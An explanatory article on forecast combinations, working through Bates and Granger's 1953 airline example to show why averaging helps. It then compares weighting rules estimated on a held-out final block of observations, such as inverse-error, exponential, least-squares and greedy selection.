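# Combining forecasts with weights estimated on the most recent held-out observations

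## What is a forecast combination, and why can it beat its best component?

A forecast combination is a single forecast made from the forecasts of two or more models, usually by averaging them. The models are called base models, or components, and many people call the result an ensemble. The simplest version uses equal weights, so every base model counts the same. Other versions use estimated weights, which the forecaster calculates from the models' past errors, so some models count more than others. Forecasters use combinations in retail, energy, economics and epidemiology, among other fields. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) found in *Forecast combinations* that papers on the subject made up 13.8% of all forecasting papers published in 2021.

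In 1906 Francis Galton attended a competition to judge the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the true weight. In 1963 Barnard published a case in which the average of two forecasts had smaller errors than either forecast. John Bates and Clive Granger introduced the general theory in 1969. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, a bibliography of more than 200 items, noted that people often consider theirs the seminal article. Bates and Granger objected to the habit of picking the better of two forecasts and discarding the other. They argued that the discarded forecast nearly always contains some information that the chosen one lacks, either because it uses different variables or because it assumes a different relationship between them. They were less confident about the second case, where combining helps only some of the time.

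### The terms, on one year of air travel

The example that opened the field is a small one. Bates and Granger took the passenger miles that airlines flew in each month of 1953, and two base models that forecast them. Exponential smoothing forecasts from an average of past values in which recent values count most. The Box-Jenkins model forecasts from past values together with its own past errors. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reprint the errors month by month:

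| Month (1953) | Exponential smoothing | Box-Jenkins | Simple average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| February | 6 | −10 | −2 |
| March | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| April | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| May | 3 | −9 | −3 |
| June | −17 | −22 | −19.5 |
| July | −24 | 10 | −7 |
| August | −16 | 2 | −7 |
| September | −12 | −11 | −11.5 |
| October | −9 | −10 | −9.5 |
| November | −12 | −12 | −12 |
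| December | −13 | −7 | −10 |
| **Mean squared error** | **196** | **188** | **150** |

The series is the monthly mileage figures in time order. A forecast for March that uses data up to the end of February has a *forecast origin* in February and a *horizon* of one month. The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, so the error of 18 for March means that the exponential smoothing forecast was 18 too low. The *mean squared error*, or MSE, is the average of the twelve squared errors. Because the errors are squared, one miss of 20 adds as much to the MSE as four misses of 10.

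A series is *stationary* if its level, its variability and its dependence on its own past stay the same over time. Air travel is non-stationary because it grows over the years and peaks in summer. Some series also go through a *structural break*, a lasting change in the process that generates them, such as when a border closes or a tax changes. Changes in *relative accuracy*, meaning how the base models' errors compare with one another, matter just as much for combining, and they can happen even when the series itself looks stable.

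### Leave-last-out validation

To estimate weights, a forecaster needs to know how well each model predicts observations that were not used to fit it. In *leave-last-out validation*, the forecaster withholds the most recent stretch of the series, called the *validation block*, and fits the base models to everything before it. Each model then forecasts the validation block, and the forecaster gives more weight to the models with smaller errors. The forecaster scores the finished combination on the *test block*, a still later set of observations used for neither fitting nor weighting.

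The name "leave-last-out validation" is rare, but the practice is common, and most forecasters would call it holding out the last block. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, calls a single split like this "fixed origin" evaluation and warns that one outlier or level shift in the held-out block can make a poor model look better than a good one. The usual remedy is *rolling-origin evaluation*, also known as time series cross-validation, which repeats the evaluation from several successive origins. Svetunkov illustrates it with 25 observations and eight origins, starting at the fifteenth observation, and at each origin refits the model and forecasts three steps ahead. The developers of Stan, a statistical modelling package, use "leave-future-out cross-validation" for any scheme that tests a model only on observations later than those used to fit it. Leave-last-out validation is then the case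 with a single origin at the end of the series. The term does not cover random cross-validation, which draws the withheld observations from anywhere in the series.

### What averaging guarantees

In the airline table, the average has an MSE of 150, well below that of either model. Part of that gain was certain in advance, and the rest depended on the data.

The certain part needs only a little algebra. Give each base model $i$ a weight $w_i$, with no weight below zero and all of them summing to one. This is the usual constraint, and it keeps the combined forecast between the lowest and the highest base forecast. Write $f_i$ for the forecast of model $i$, $f_c$ for the combined forecast, and $e_i$ and $e_c$ for their errors. Each model's error is the combined error plus the distance between the two forecasts:

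$$e_i = e_c + (f_c - f_i).$$

Square both sides and take the weighted average over the models. The cross term vanishes, because the weighted distances from the combined forecast sum to zero. What remains is

$$e_c^2 = \sum_i w_i e_i^2 \;-\; \sum_i w_i (f_i - f_c)^2.$$

The last sum measures how much the base models disagree, and it cannot be negative when the weights are non-negative. So the combination's squared error never exceeds the weighted average of its components' squared errors. This holds for every observation, even if the models are biased or the series is unstable.

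With two models and equal weights, the disagreement term is a quarter of the squared gap between the two forecasts. In July 1953 the errors were −24 and 10, so the squared errors were 576 and 100, which average 338. The forecasts were 34 apart, a quarter of 34² is 289, and the combination's squared error was 338 − 289 = 49. In November both models missed by −12, so averaging gained nothing. Over the whole year the two models' MSEs average 192 and the disagreement term averages 42, which gives the combination's MSE of 150 in the table.

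July alone supplied more than half of that 42, so the most famous example in the field depends rather heavily on one month. Without July, the average only narrowly beats the better model, which is then exponential smoothing, at 159 against 162.

The guarantee only compares the combination with the *average* component, so the combination can still do worse than the best one. In August the errors were −16 and 2, so the average missed by −7, and Box-Jenkins alone would have done much better. For an equal-weight average of two models to beat the better of them over a whole period, the disagreement term has to exceed half the difference between their MSEs. In the airline year the disagreement term was 42 and half the difference was about 4, so the average easily met this condition. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, similarly derives that for any number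 of unbiased forecasts, the simple average can't have a larger error variance than the worst component but can have a larger one than the best.

In 2005, Koning and colleagues re-examined the M3 competition, a large public contest of forecasting methods in which the organisers had entered a combination of three methods. They found that the combination beat two of its three components only a little more than half the time, according to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026).

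### The best weight for two models

Whether a combination beats its best component depends on how correlated the components' errors are. Bates and Granger worked this out for two models. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* derive it step by step for a company with one sales forecast from its econometricians and another from its regional managers.

Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero. The errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation $\rho$. Put weight $w$ on the first forecast and $1-w$ on the second. The combined error is $w e_1 + (1-w) e_2$, which also averages zero, so its MSE is simply its variance:

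$$\sigma_c^2 = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

As a function of $w$ this is a U-shaped curve. At $w=1$ its height is the first model's variance, and at $w=0$ the second's. To find the bottom, set the derivative to zero:

$$2w\sigma_1^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_2^2 + 2(1-2w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 0,$$

and solve for the best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

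The second derivative is twice the variance of $e_1 - e_2$, which is positive unless the two errors are identical, so this is a minimum. Putting $w^*$ back into the variance gives

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

If the two models are equally accurate, the best weight is one half whatever the correlation. Otherwise the correlation matters a lot. Let the first model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the second's 12, so that the variances are 100 and 144:

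| Correlation of the errors | Best weight on the first model | Variance at the best weight | Variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 59 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 87 | 91 |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 94.5 | 100 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 100 | 111 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 98 | 115 |

When the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weights reduce the error variance to 87, compared with 100 for the better model alone. Equal weights reduce it to 91, which is most of the gain. At a correlation of 0.9, equal weights give a variance of 115, clearly worse than the better model alone, and the best weight on the better model is above one.

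The curve is also quite flat near its minimum. Missing $w^*$ by $d$ adds $d^2$ times the variance of $e_1 - e_2$. At a correlation of 0.5 that variance is 124, so moving the weight from 0.68 to 0.5 adds about 4. Since the curve is symmetric around its minimum, any weight between about 0.36 and 1 beats the better model, and this range includes equal weights. In the airline data, the best fixed weight on exponential smoothing, chosen with full hindsight, would have been 0.47, which would have lowered the MSE by roughly 0.1 compared with the simple average.

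### When the better model gains from the worse one

Start with all the weight on the better model, call it model 1, and move a small amount $\epsilon$ to the other. To a first approximation the variance changes by

$$-2\epsilon(\sigma_1^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2).$$

It falls if the covariance of the two errors, $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, is smaller than the better model's own variance. Dividing through, the condition is

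$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2},$$

that is, the correlation must lie below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. With 10 and 12 the threshold is 0.83. Under this condition there is some mix with positive weights that beats both models.

So even a rather bad model can improve a combination. For example, a second model might have a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.2 with the first. The ratio of the standard deviations is 0.33, which is above the correlation, so the condition holds. But the best weight on the bad model is under 0.05 and lowers the variance only from 100 to 98, while equal weights would raise it to 280. A forecaster can therefore use the condition to check whether combining can help, but not to judge how much.

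Equal weights face a stricter test. They beat the better model only if

$$\rho < \frac{3\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

which for 10 and 12 comes to 0.65. Even with uncorrelated errors the second model's variance must be less than three times the first's.

A forecaster therefore wants two models that are about equally accurate and make their errors on different occasions. Ideally, their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth so that the errors cancel. Wang and colleagues point out that this rarely happens in practice, because people tend to build their models from overlapping data and with similar methods. The airline models' forecasts fell on opposite sides of the truth in five of the twelve months, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.55 over the year.

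### More than two models

For $n$ models, collect the variances and covariances of the errors in an $n \times n$ matrix $\Sigma$ and write $\iota$ for a column of $n$ ones. The best weights that sum to one, and the variance they achieve, are

$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\iota}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota}, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota}.$$

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues prove in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this variance is never larger than that of any single component. It matches the variance of model $j$ only if every other model's covariance with $j$ equals $j$'s own variance. If the errors are uncorrelated, each model's weight is proportional to one over its error variance.

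The proof assumes that $\Sigma$ is known. With ten models, a forecaster who doesn't know $\Sigma$ has to estimate ten variances and 45 covariances from past errors, which makes the weights uncertain too. Claeskens and colleagues show that the guarantee no longer holds when the weights are estimated.

For equal weights Käso reduces the whole matrix to two numbers, the average variance $\bar V$ and the average covariance $\bar C$ between pairs:

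$$\sigma_{\text{equal}}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\bar V + \frac{n-1}{n}\bar C.$$

With ten models, the variances get 10% of the weight in this sum and the covariances get 90%. Adding models reduces the part of the error that is particular to each model but not the part they share. Suppose every model has an error variance of 100 and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging two models gives an error variance of 75, averaging ten gives 55, and averaging a hundred gives 50.5. Adding more models of the same kind can't bring it below 50. If the correlation is 0.9, the limit is 90, so averaging can reduce the error variance by at most 10%.

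### Weights below zero

In the row of the table for a correlation of 0.9, the best weight on the better model is 1.29, which leaves −0.29 for the other. A negative weight looks like a mistake, but it has a sensible reading. The combined forecast is

$$f_1 + 0.29\,(f_1 - f_2).$$

If the better model forecasts 100 and the worse one 110, the combined forecast is about 97, outside the range of both. This happens because the two models nearly always err in the same direction, and the worse model tends to err further. When the worse model's forecast is higher, both are probably too high, and the gap between them helps estimate how far to correct. If the errors were perfectly correlated, with the worse model's error always 1.2 times the better model's, weights of 6 on the better model and −5 on the worse would cancel the error completely.

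Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, study this case at length. With two models, one weight is negative exactly when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the standard deviations, which is the same threshold as before. At the threshold, the worse model gets a weight of zero. This happens, for instance, when its forecast is the better model's forecast plus unrelated noise, because it then adds no information.

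With more models, even one that is as accurate as the others can get a negative weight, so an optimal weight is a poor measure of how good a model is. For example, if three of four equally accurate models have errors uncorrelated with each other, and the fourth has errors with a correlation of 0.4 with each of the three, the formula assigns 0.375 to each of the three and −0.125 to the fourth. The fourth gets a negative weight because its errors largely repeat theirs.

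Negative weights are a problem because they appear where the formula is most sensitive to its inputs. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.95 and both have a standard deviation of 10, the best weight on the first model is 0.5. Raising the first model's standard deviation to 11 changes that weight to −0.38, while raising the second's to 11 instead changes it to 1.38. A dozen forecast errors are too few to reliably estimate a standard deviation to within 10%, so the estimated weight could land almost anywhere in that range.

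Most forecasters rule out negative weights, either by setting them to zero after estimation or by constraining the estimation. Radchenko and colleagues find that this helps because it makes the weights more stable, but that zero is an arbitrary lower limit, so they let the data choose the limit instead. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, the tuned limit could improve on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for output growth and more than 20% for unemployment. These gains are large for this literature, but they come from one survey, and the method adds one more quantity to tune.

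A cruder way to keep the weights between zero and one is to ignore the correlation and weight each model in proportion to one over its error variance. In the example with error standard deviations of 10 and 12, this gives the first model a weight of 0.59 whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined forecast has an error variance of 88, close to the optimum of 87. At 0.9 the variance is 111, compared with 100 for the first model alone, so the forecaster would do better to drop the second model.

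### What bias changes

So far we have assumed that the errors average zero. A biased model's errors do not, and its MSE is its variance plus the square of its bias. If the two models have biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, the combination has a bias of $w b_1 + (1-w) b_2$, and its MSE is the square of that bias plus the variance given earlier. Radchenko and colleagues give a formula for the best weight that has the same form as before, but with each variance $\sigma_i^2$ replaced by $\sigma_i^2 + b_i^2$ and the covariance replaced by $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 + b_1 b_2$.

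How much bias hurts a combination depends on whether the models' biases have the same sign. In the earlier example, where the errors have standard deviations of 10 and 12 and a correlation of 0.5, the best combination has an MSE of 87 when neither model is biased. If the first model has a bias of 5 and the second a bias of −5, their individual MSEs rise to 125 and 169. The best weight on the first model falls from 0.68 to 0.60, and the combination's MSE rises only to 89 because the two biases almost cancel. If both models have a bias of 5, the best weight stays at 0.68 and the combination's MSE rises to 112, because any weights that sum to one leave the bias at 5.

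Kim and colleagues found an example of this in forecasts of electricity demand for seven European zones. The first published demand figure is provisional, and a settled figure follows months later. When the researchers trained their correction models on the provisional figures and scored them on the settled ones, the models shared a bias that no reweighting could remove, and the combination improved the forecast in four of the seven zones. When they trained the models on the settled figures, the combination improved the forecast in all seven.

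A forecaster can remove a steady bias by regressing the actual values on the base forecasts and a constant, which absorbs the bias. Granger and Ramanathan proposed this method in 1984, and it doesn't require the weights to sum to one. A bias that comes and goes needs a correction that reacts faster. In the airline data, both models forecast too high every month from September to December, by similar amounts, so averaging them did almost nothing to reduce the error. Liu and Vasnev measured a correlation of about 0.54 between each month's combined error and the next. When they added half of the previous month's error to each combined forecast, the MSE fell from 150 to 103. That 31% cut is larger than the 20% that combining had achieved over the better model, but it comes from one year of data, and the correction factor of one half is close to the correlation in those same twelve errors. Liu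 and Vasnev also tried such corrections on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, where the corrections often improved accuracy, but the benefit largely disappeared at a horizon of four quarters.

### When relative accuracy changes

All these formulas treat the variances, correlations and biases as fixed. In a non-stationary series they may drift or jump, and the best weight changes with them. Such instability is also a standard argument for combining. Some models adapt quickly after a structural break and others slowly, and Wang and colleagues list mixing the two as one likely reason combinations do well.

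In the 1953 data, exponential smoothing had an MSE of 164 from January to June, and Box-Jenkins had 289. A forecaster who held out those six months and weighted the models by their errors would have given exponential smoothing more weight for the rest of the year. From July to December, however, exponential smoothing had an MSE of 228 and Box-Jenkins had 86. The simple average of the two forecasts came second in each half, with MSEs of 206 and 94, but its MSE over the whole year was the lowest of the three.

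## How are weights computed from the last held-out observations?

A weighting rule turns the base models' errors on the validation block into weights. From January to June 1953, exponential smoothing had an MSE of 164 and Box-Jenkins had an MSE of 289. With these errors, different rules give exponential smoothing a weight of 57%, 78%, 100% or 126%. The steps before and after the rule hardly vary.

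### The procedure

1. Withhold the last stretch of the series as the validation block. Adhikari and Agrawal (2013), in *Combining Multiple Time Series Models Through A Robust Weighted Mechanism*, make it as long as the stretch they want to forecast. Cerqueira and Torgo (2023), in *Multi-output Ensembles for Multi-step Forecasting*, take the last 30% of the training data.
2. Fit every base model to the observations before the block. This includes any automatic choices, such as how many past values a model uses.
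3. Forecast the block with each model, at the horizon that matters. Someone who orders stock three months ahead should score three-month-ahead forecasts.
4. Compare the forecasts with the withheld observations and compute each model's errors.
5. Turn the errors into weights.
6. Refit every base model on all the data, including the block.
7. Forecast the future with each refitted model.
8. Multiply each forecast by its weight and add them up.

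Steps 3 and 4 involve a delay. The error of a three-month-ahead forecast made in March only becomes known in June, so at the end of June the forecaster has no three-month errors for forecasts made in April or May. A backtest that uses those errors to compute the June weights relies on information the forecaster would not have had. Guo, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand*, describe one of their weighting schemes as based on the base models' "contemporaneous" forecast errors. If that means the errors for the week being forecast, no hospital could have computed the weights in time, and the scheme's low errors in their comparison are little evidence of how well weighting on recent performance works.

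### What refitting assumes

Step 5 computes weights for models fitted without the validation block, but step 8 applies those weights to models refitted with it. The procedure therefore assumes that refitting leaves the models' relative accuracy roughly unchanged.

Weights computed on the held-out block may not suit the models once they are refitted to the full series. With 60 monthly observations and a block of 12, refitting gives each model 25% more data. A neural network may improve a lot from that, while a model that repeats last year's value for the same month has nothing to estimate and can't improve in the same way. The network's weight will then be too low. If a model's specification is selected automatically, refitting may also select a different one, and the model's weight will then be based on the old specification's forecasts.

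A structural break inside the block can also make the weights misleading. Suppose the level of a series drops in the third month of the block. If the forecaster makes all the block's forecasts from one origin, every model misses the drop, and the one that happened to forecast lowest looks best. Refitting then includes the drop in every model's data, so the old ranking is little help in predicting which models will handle the new level well. Adhikari and Agrawal consider this way of setting weights especially suitable for series with regular patterns, such as stationary or seasonal ones.

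The forecaster could skip the refit in step 6 and use the models exactly as scored. The weights would then match the models, but the models would not be fitted to the latest 12 observations, which are usually the most informative, so most forecasters refit. Fixing each model's specification at step 2 and updating only its parameters at step 6 avoids the worst mismatch between the weights and the refitted models.

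### Inverse-error weights

The simplest rule is to give a weight of one to the model with the lowest error on the held-out block. A tiny difference in the errors can then move the whole weight from one model to another.

Inverse-error weights respond more gradually. Write $L_i$ for the MSE of model $i$ on the block. The weights are

$$w_i = \frac{L_i^{-k}}{\sum_j L_j^{-k}},$$

where $k$ sets how strongly the weights favour the better models. With $k=0$ the weights are equal. With $k=\tfrac12$ they are proportional to one over the root of the MSE, which is inverse-error weighting. With $k=1$ they are proportional to one over the MSE itself, which is inverse-squared-error weighting. As $k$ grows, the rule approaches picking the best model. Wang and colleagues credit the version with a free $k$ to Stock and Watson.

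For January to June 1953, exponential smoothing gets a weight of 0.57 with $k=\tfrac12$, 0.64 with $k=1$ and 0.76 with $k=2$. The unit of measurement doesn't affect the weights, because they depend on the two MSEs only through their ratio.

These weights never drop a bad model completely, so many bad models can together outweigh a good one. If one model has an MSE of 100 and nine others have 400, the good model gets a weight of 0.31 with $k=1$, and the nine bad ones share the remaining 0.69. Many forecasters therefore prune first. Cerqueira and Torgo start with 40 models and discard the worst quarter on the validation block before weighting the rest.

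On a very short block, the rule instead gives nearly all the weight to a model that happens to forecast the actual value almost exactly, and an error of exactly zero makes the formula divide by zero. In August 1953, Box-Jenkins missed by 2 and exponential smoothing by 16, so weights based on August alone would give Box-Jenkins 98% of the weight in September.

A forecaster can avoid this by using ranks. *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package* (Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer, 2018) describes inverse-rank weights, which are proportional to 1 for the best model, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. With two models, the better one always gets two thirds of the weight, however much more accurate it is.

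### Exponential weights

Exponential weights depend on the difference between the models' errors instead of their ratio:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\eta L_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-\eta L_j)}.$$

The tuning parameter $\eta$ has the same role as $k$. When $\eta$ is zero, the weights are equal, and when it is very large, the best model gets nearly all the weight. Unlike inverse-error weights, these weights can be very close to zero for a bad model without concentrating on the single best one, so they suit a large pool with several good models.

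Choosing $\eta$ is difficult because its effect depends on the units. In the first half of 1953 the two MSEs differed by 125. With $\eta = 0.001$, exponential smoothing gets a weight of 0.53, with 0.01 it gets 0.78, and with 0.1 it gets more than 0.9999. Recording the same miles in units ten times smaller would make every squared error a hundred times larger, so an $\eta$ of 0.001 would act like 0.1. Dividing all the errors by their average first removes this dependence, but the forecaster still has to choose $\eta$, usually by trying several values on earlier validation blocks.

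The weights also depend on whether $L_i$ is an average or a total. A longer block leaves the weights about as concentrated as before if $L_i$ is an average, but if it is a total, a steady difference between two models accumulates and the weights move towards the better one as the block gets longer.

*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) includes a version without a tuning parameter, in which the weights are proportional to $\exp(1/L_i)$. These weights still depend on the scale of the losses. Losses of 0.8 and 1.0 give the better model a weight of 0.56, while losses of 0.08 and 0.10 give it 0.92, though its loss is 20% lower in both cases.

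Forecasters sometimes use the same exponential form with an information criterion, such as Akaike's, in place of the held-out error. An information criterion measures how well a model fits the data it was estimated on, with a penalty for the number of parameters. These weights need no validation block, but they don't take into account the errors of actual forecasts.

### Least squares

All the rules so far score each model separately. Least squares instead sets the weights jointly to minimize the combination's sum of squared errors on the block, so it accounts for the correlation between the models' errors.

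Granger and Ramanathan considered three versions of a regression of the actual values on the base forecasts, which Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) describe in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. One has no constraint. Another adds a constant, which absorbs a steady bias. The third makes the weights sum to one, and its solution is the same as Bates and Granger's optimal-weight formula with estimated variances and covariances.

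The sum of the weights matters because of an identity that Zou and colleagues take from Diebold. If the weights sum to $s$, the combined error is

$$e_c = (1-s)\,y + \sum_i w_i e_i,$$

where $y$ is the actual value. Suppose the weights sum to 0.95 and the base models are all exactly right. At a level of 1,000 the combination is 50 too low, and if the series grows to 2,000 it is 100 too low. A regression on a stable series can correct for this with its constant, but the correction no longer fits once the level changes.

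Weiss and colleagues give an example with five models of monthly electricity supply in the United Kingdom. They estimated the free regression on 84 months of one-month-ahead forecasts and got weights of 1.98, 0.21, 0.02, −0.21 and −1.04, plus a constant of 962 gigawatt-hours. The weights sum to 0.96, so with the constant added, the combination matches the models if they all forecast about 24,900, but forecasts about 34,610 if they all forecast 35,000. Despite the extreme weights, the combination had a mean absolute error of 536 over the next 39 months, compared with 573 for the simple average and 540 for the best single model. The gain over that single model is less than 1%, on one series, and the forecasters had 84 held-out errors per model, far more than most people who hold out a last block have.

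Unconstrained least squares overfits when the block is short. Five models and a constant make six coefficients, which can usually fit six observations perfectly, however bad the models are. Even with two models and weights that sum to one, fitting the weights to a single observation can produce a large error on the next. In April 1953 the two models' errors were 18 and 22, so weights of 5.5 and −4.5 make the combined error zero. In May the errors were 3 and −9, and the same weights give a combined error of 57.

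Constrained least squares requires every weight to be at least zero and the weights to sum to one. The solution has no closed formula, but standard quadratic programming software finds it quickly. For January to June 1953, the weights are 1.26 and −0.26 when they only have to sum to one, and adding the non-negativity constraint changes them to 1 and 0.

Zou and colleagues explain why the constraint makes the weights more stable. The constrained solution equals the unconstrained solution for a covariance matrix with smaller covariances for the models that would otherwise get negative weights. In the 1953 half-year, the average product of the two models' errors was 185. The constraint has the same effect as lowering that average to 164 and the MSE of Box-Jenkins from 289 to 246. This amounts to assuming the errors are slightly less correlated than they looked on the block, which is usually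 a reasonable correction because short blocks often give extreme estimates.

With squared errors, one large miss can also dominate the fit. Least absolute deviation regression minimises the sum of absolute errors instead, so it gives more weight than least squares does to a model that is usually good but occasionally misses very badly. Weiss and colleagues note that whether this is an advantage depends on how much such misses matter to the user. They favour least absolute deviation when the base forecasts are highly correlated, because small changes in the data can then shift least-squares weights greatly.

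### Greedy ensemble selection

Greedy ensemble selection, which Caruana and colleagues introduced in 2004, builds the weights one model at a time. AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series*, the manual of an open-source forecasting package, describes it as the package's default. The algorithm starts with an empty ensemble. In each round, it tries adding each base model, averages the members' forecasts, and keeps the addition that gives the lowest error on the validation data. It can add the same model more than once. The algorithm runs for 100 rounds by default, and each model's weight is the fraction of rounds in which the algorithm chose it.

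Run on all twelve months of 1953, the algorithm first picks Box-Jenkins, which has the lower MSE. It then adds exponential smoothing, which lowers the MSE from 188 to 150, then Box-Jenkins again, then exponential smoothing. After 100 rounds it has picked exponential smoothing 47 times, which matches the best fixed weight in hindsight, 0.47. Run on January to June alone, it picks exponential smoothing every time.

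The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and models that never help get a weight of exactly zero. The method works with any error measure, including ones that regression software handles poorly. With few rounds the weights are coarse, so after five rounds every weight is a multiple of 0.2. The combination is then close to an equal-weight average of a few selected models, which can be an advantage when the validation block is too short to estimate finer differences between the weights.

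### The weighted median

The rules above produce weights for an average, but a forecaster can also use these weights to take a median. To find the weighted median, the forecaster sorts the base forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order. The combined forecast is the first one at which the running total reaches one half.

Suppose three models forecast 100, 104 and 150, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The weighted average is 121, and the weighted median is 104. If the third forecast were 1,500 because of a software fault, the average would rise to 661 and the median would stay at 104.

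Once a model has more than half the weight, the weighted median always equals that model's forecast, so with two models it picks the one with the larger weight. Averaging the two airline models' forecasts partly cancelled their errors, and the weighted median would have lost that benefit entirely. It makes more sense with five or more models, none of them dominant.

### The rules on the same six months

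The table gives the weight each rule would have put on exponential smoothing based on data from January to June 1953, the MSE with those weights over the same six months, and the MSE from July to December with the weights unchanged.

| Rule | Weight on exponential smoothing | MSE, January–June | MSE, July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 206 | 94 |
| Inverse error | 0.57 | 197 | 105 |
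| Inverse squared error | 0.64 | 190 | 119 |
| Inverse rank | 0.67 | 187 | 125 |
| Exponential, $\eta = 0.01$ | 0.78 | 177 | 153 |
| Best model, greedy selection, constrained least squares or weighted median | 1.00 | 164 | 228 |
| Least squares, weights sum to one | 1.26 | 158 | 349 |

The better a rule did on the held-out months, the worse it did afterwards. This example is unusually unfavorable because the models' ranking reversed in July. If exponential smoothing had stayed ahead by the same margin, the order in the last column would have been reversed. The table still shows how much the rules differ in their dependence on a stable ranking.

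### Bates and Granger's own methods

Bates and Granger didn't use a single fixed block. They updated the weights as each new error came in. In their setting with two forecasts, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reproduces, the combined forecast is

$$C_T = k_T f_{1,T} + (1-k_T) f_{2,T},$$

and the subscript on $k_T$ means that the weight can change at every step. They proposed five ways of computing it, which Wang and colleagues extend to any number of models and any horizon:

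- *Inverse squared errors over a window.* Add up each model's squared errors over the last $\nu$ periods and weight by the inverse of the sum.
- *Covariances over a window.* Estimate the variances and covariances from the last $\nu$ errors and put them into the optimal-weight formula.
- *Smoothed weights.* Take a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous weight and $1-\alpha$ of the new inverse-squared-error weight.
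- *Discounted squared errors.* Use all past errors, but multiply each squared error by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ at least one, so that later errors count more.
- *Discounted covariances.* Apply the same discounting to the variances and covariances in the optimal-weight formula.

The methods can give quite different answers. Exponential smoothing had the smaller error in each of the first six months of 1953 and then missed by 24 in July, when Box-Jenkins missed by 10. For the August forecast they give these weights:

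| Method | Setting | Weight on exponential smoothing in August |
|---|---|---|
| Covariances over a window | All seven months | 0.58 |
| Inverse squared errors over a window | All seven months | 0.54 |
| Smoothed weights | $\alpha = 0.5$, one-month window | 0.43 |
| Discounted squared errors | $\gamma = 2$ | 0.37 |
| Discounted covariances | $\gamma = 2$ | 0.37 |
| Inverse squared errors over a window | July only | 0.15 |

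With $\gamma = 2$, each month counts twice as much as the month before it. The August errors were −16 and 2, so the ideal weight was 0.11, and the method with the shortest memory came closest to it. Choosing the length of that memory is a separate problem when a series keeps changing.

Methods that ignore covariances have generally done better in practice. Bates and Granger suspected that forecasters can't estimate the correlations well enough to use them, and Wang and colleagues report that two large follow-up studies supported this. In one of them, *The Combination of Forecasts* (1983), Winkler and Makridakis compared five weighting procedures and found that two beat the other three, as well as the individual methods and the simple average.

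### One set of weights, or one for each horizon?

A forecaster who needs the next 18 values can use the same weights for all of them or estimate separate weights for each horizon. Separate weights make sense when some models are good at short range and others at long range. Suppose model A has an MSE of 4 at one month and 100 at twelve months, and model B has 9 and 81. Weighting by inverse MSE at each horizon gives A a weight of 0.69 at one month and 0.45 at twelve. If the forecaster pools the errors, A gets 0.46 at both horizons, because the twelve-month errors dominate the total. Dividing each horizon's errors by their average across the models before pooling prevents this and gives A 0.57.

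Separate weights for each horizon need more data than pooled weights. A single validation block of 18 observations, forecast from one origin, contains only one error per model at each horizon. With 30 models and 18 horizons, there are 540 separate weights to estimate, compared with 30 pooled weights. Pooled weights are estimated from 18 errors per model, but these carry less information than 18 independent errors because a forecast that starts too high tends to stay too high. Rolling-origin evaluation provides more errors at each horizon. Bosch and colleagues withhold several consecutive windows, each as long as the forecast horizon, refit the base models before each one, and estimate the weights from all the windows together.

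Cerqueira and Torgo compared four ways of setting weights across horizons, using 3,568 series and forecasts up to 18 steps ahead: pooled weights, separate weights for each horizon, and either the one-step or the 18-step weights applied to every horizon. The choice made little difference to the average ranking. The two best combination methods did slightly better with the one-step weights, which are also the most convenient because one-step errors become known soonest. So there is little reason to estimate separate weights unless the models clearly differ by horizon and the forecaster has many forecast origins. AutoGluon's linear ensemble also uses one weight per model by default.

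With many related series, such as sales of different products, the forecaster can also pool errors across series. A held-out block that is far too short to estimate weights from one series may be long enough when a thousand series are pooled. AutoGluon offers both pooled weights and separate weights for each series. A series absent from training gets the average of the others' weights.

### When a base forecast is missing

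Some forecasts may be missing because a model fails to converge, a data supplier misses a deadline or an expert skips a survey round. If the missing forecast has a weight of 0.3, leaving it out of the sum makes the combination about 30% too low. Forecasters usually correct this by dividing the remaining weights by their sum.

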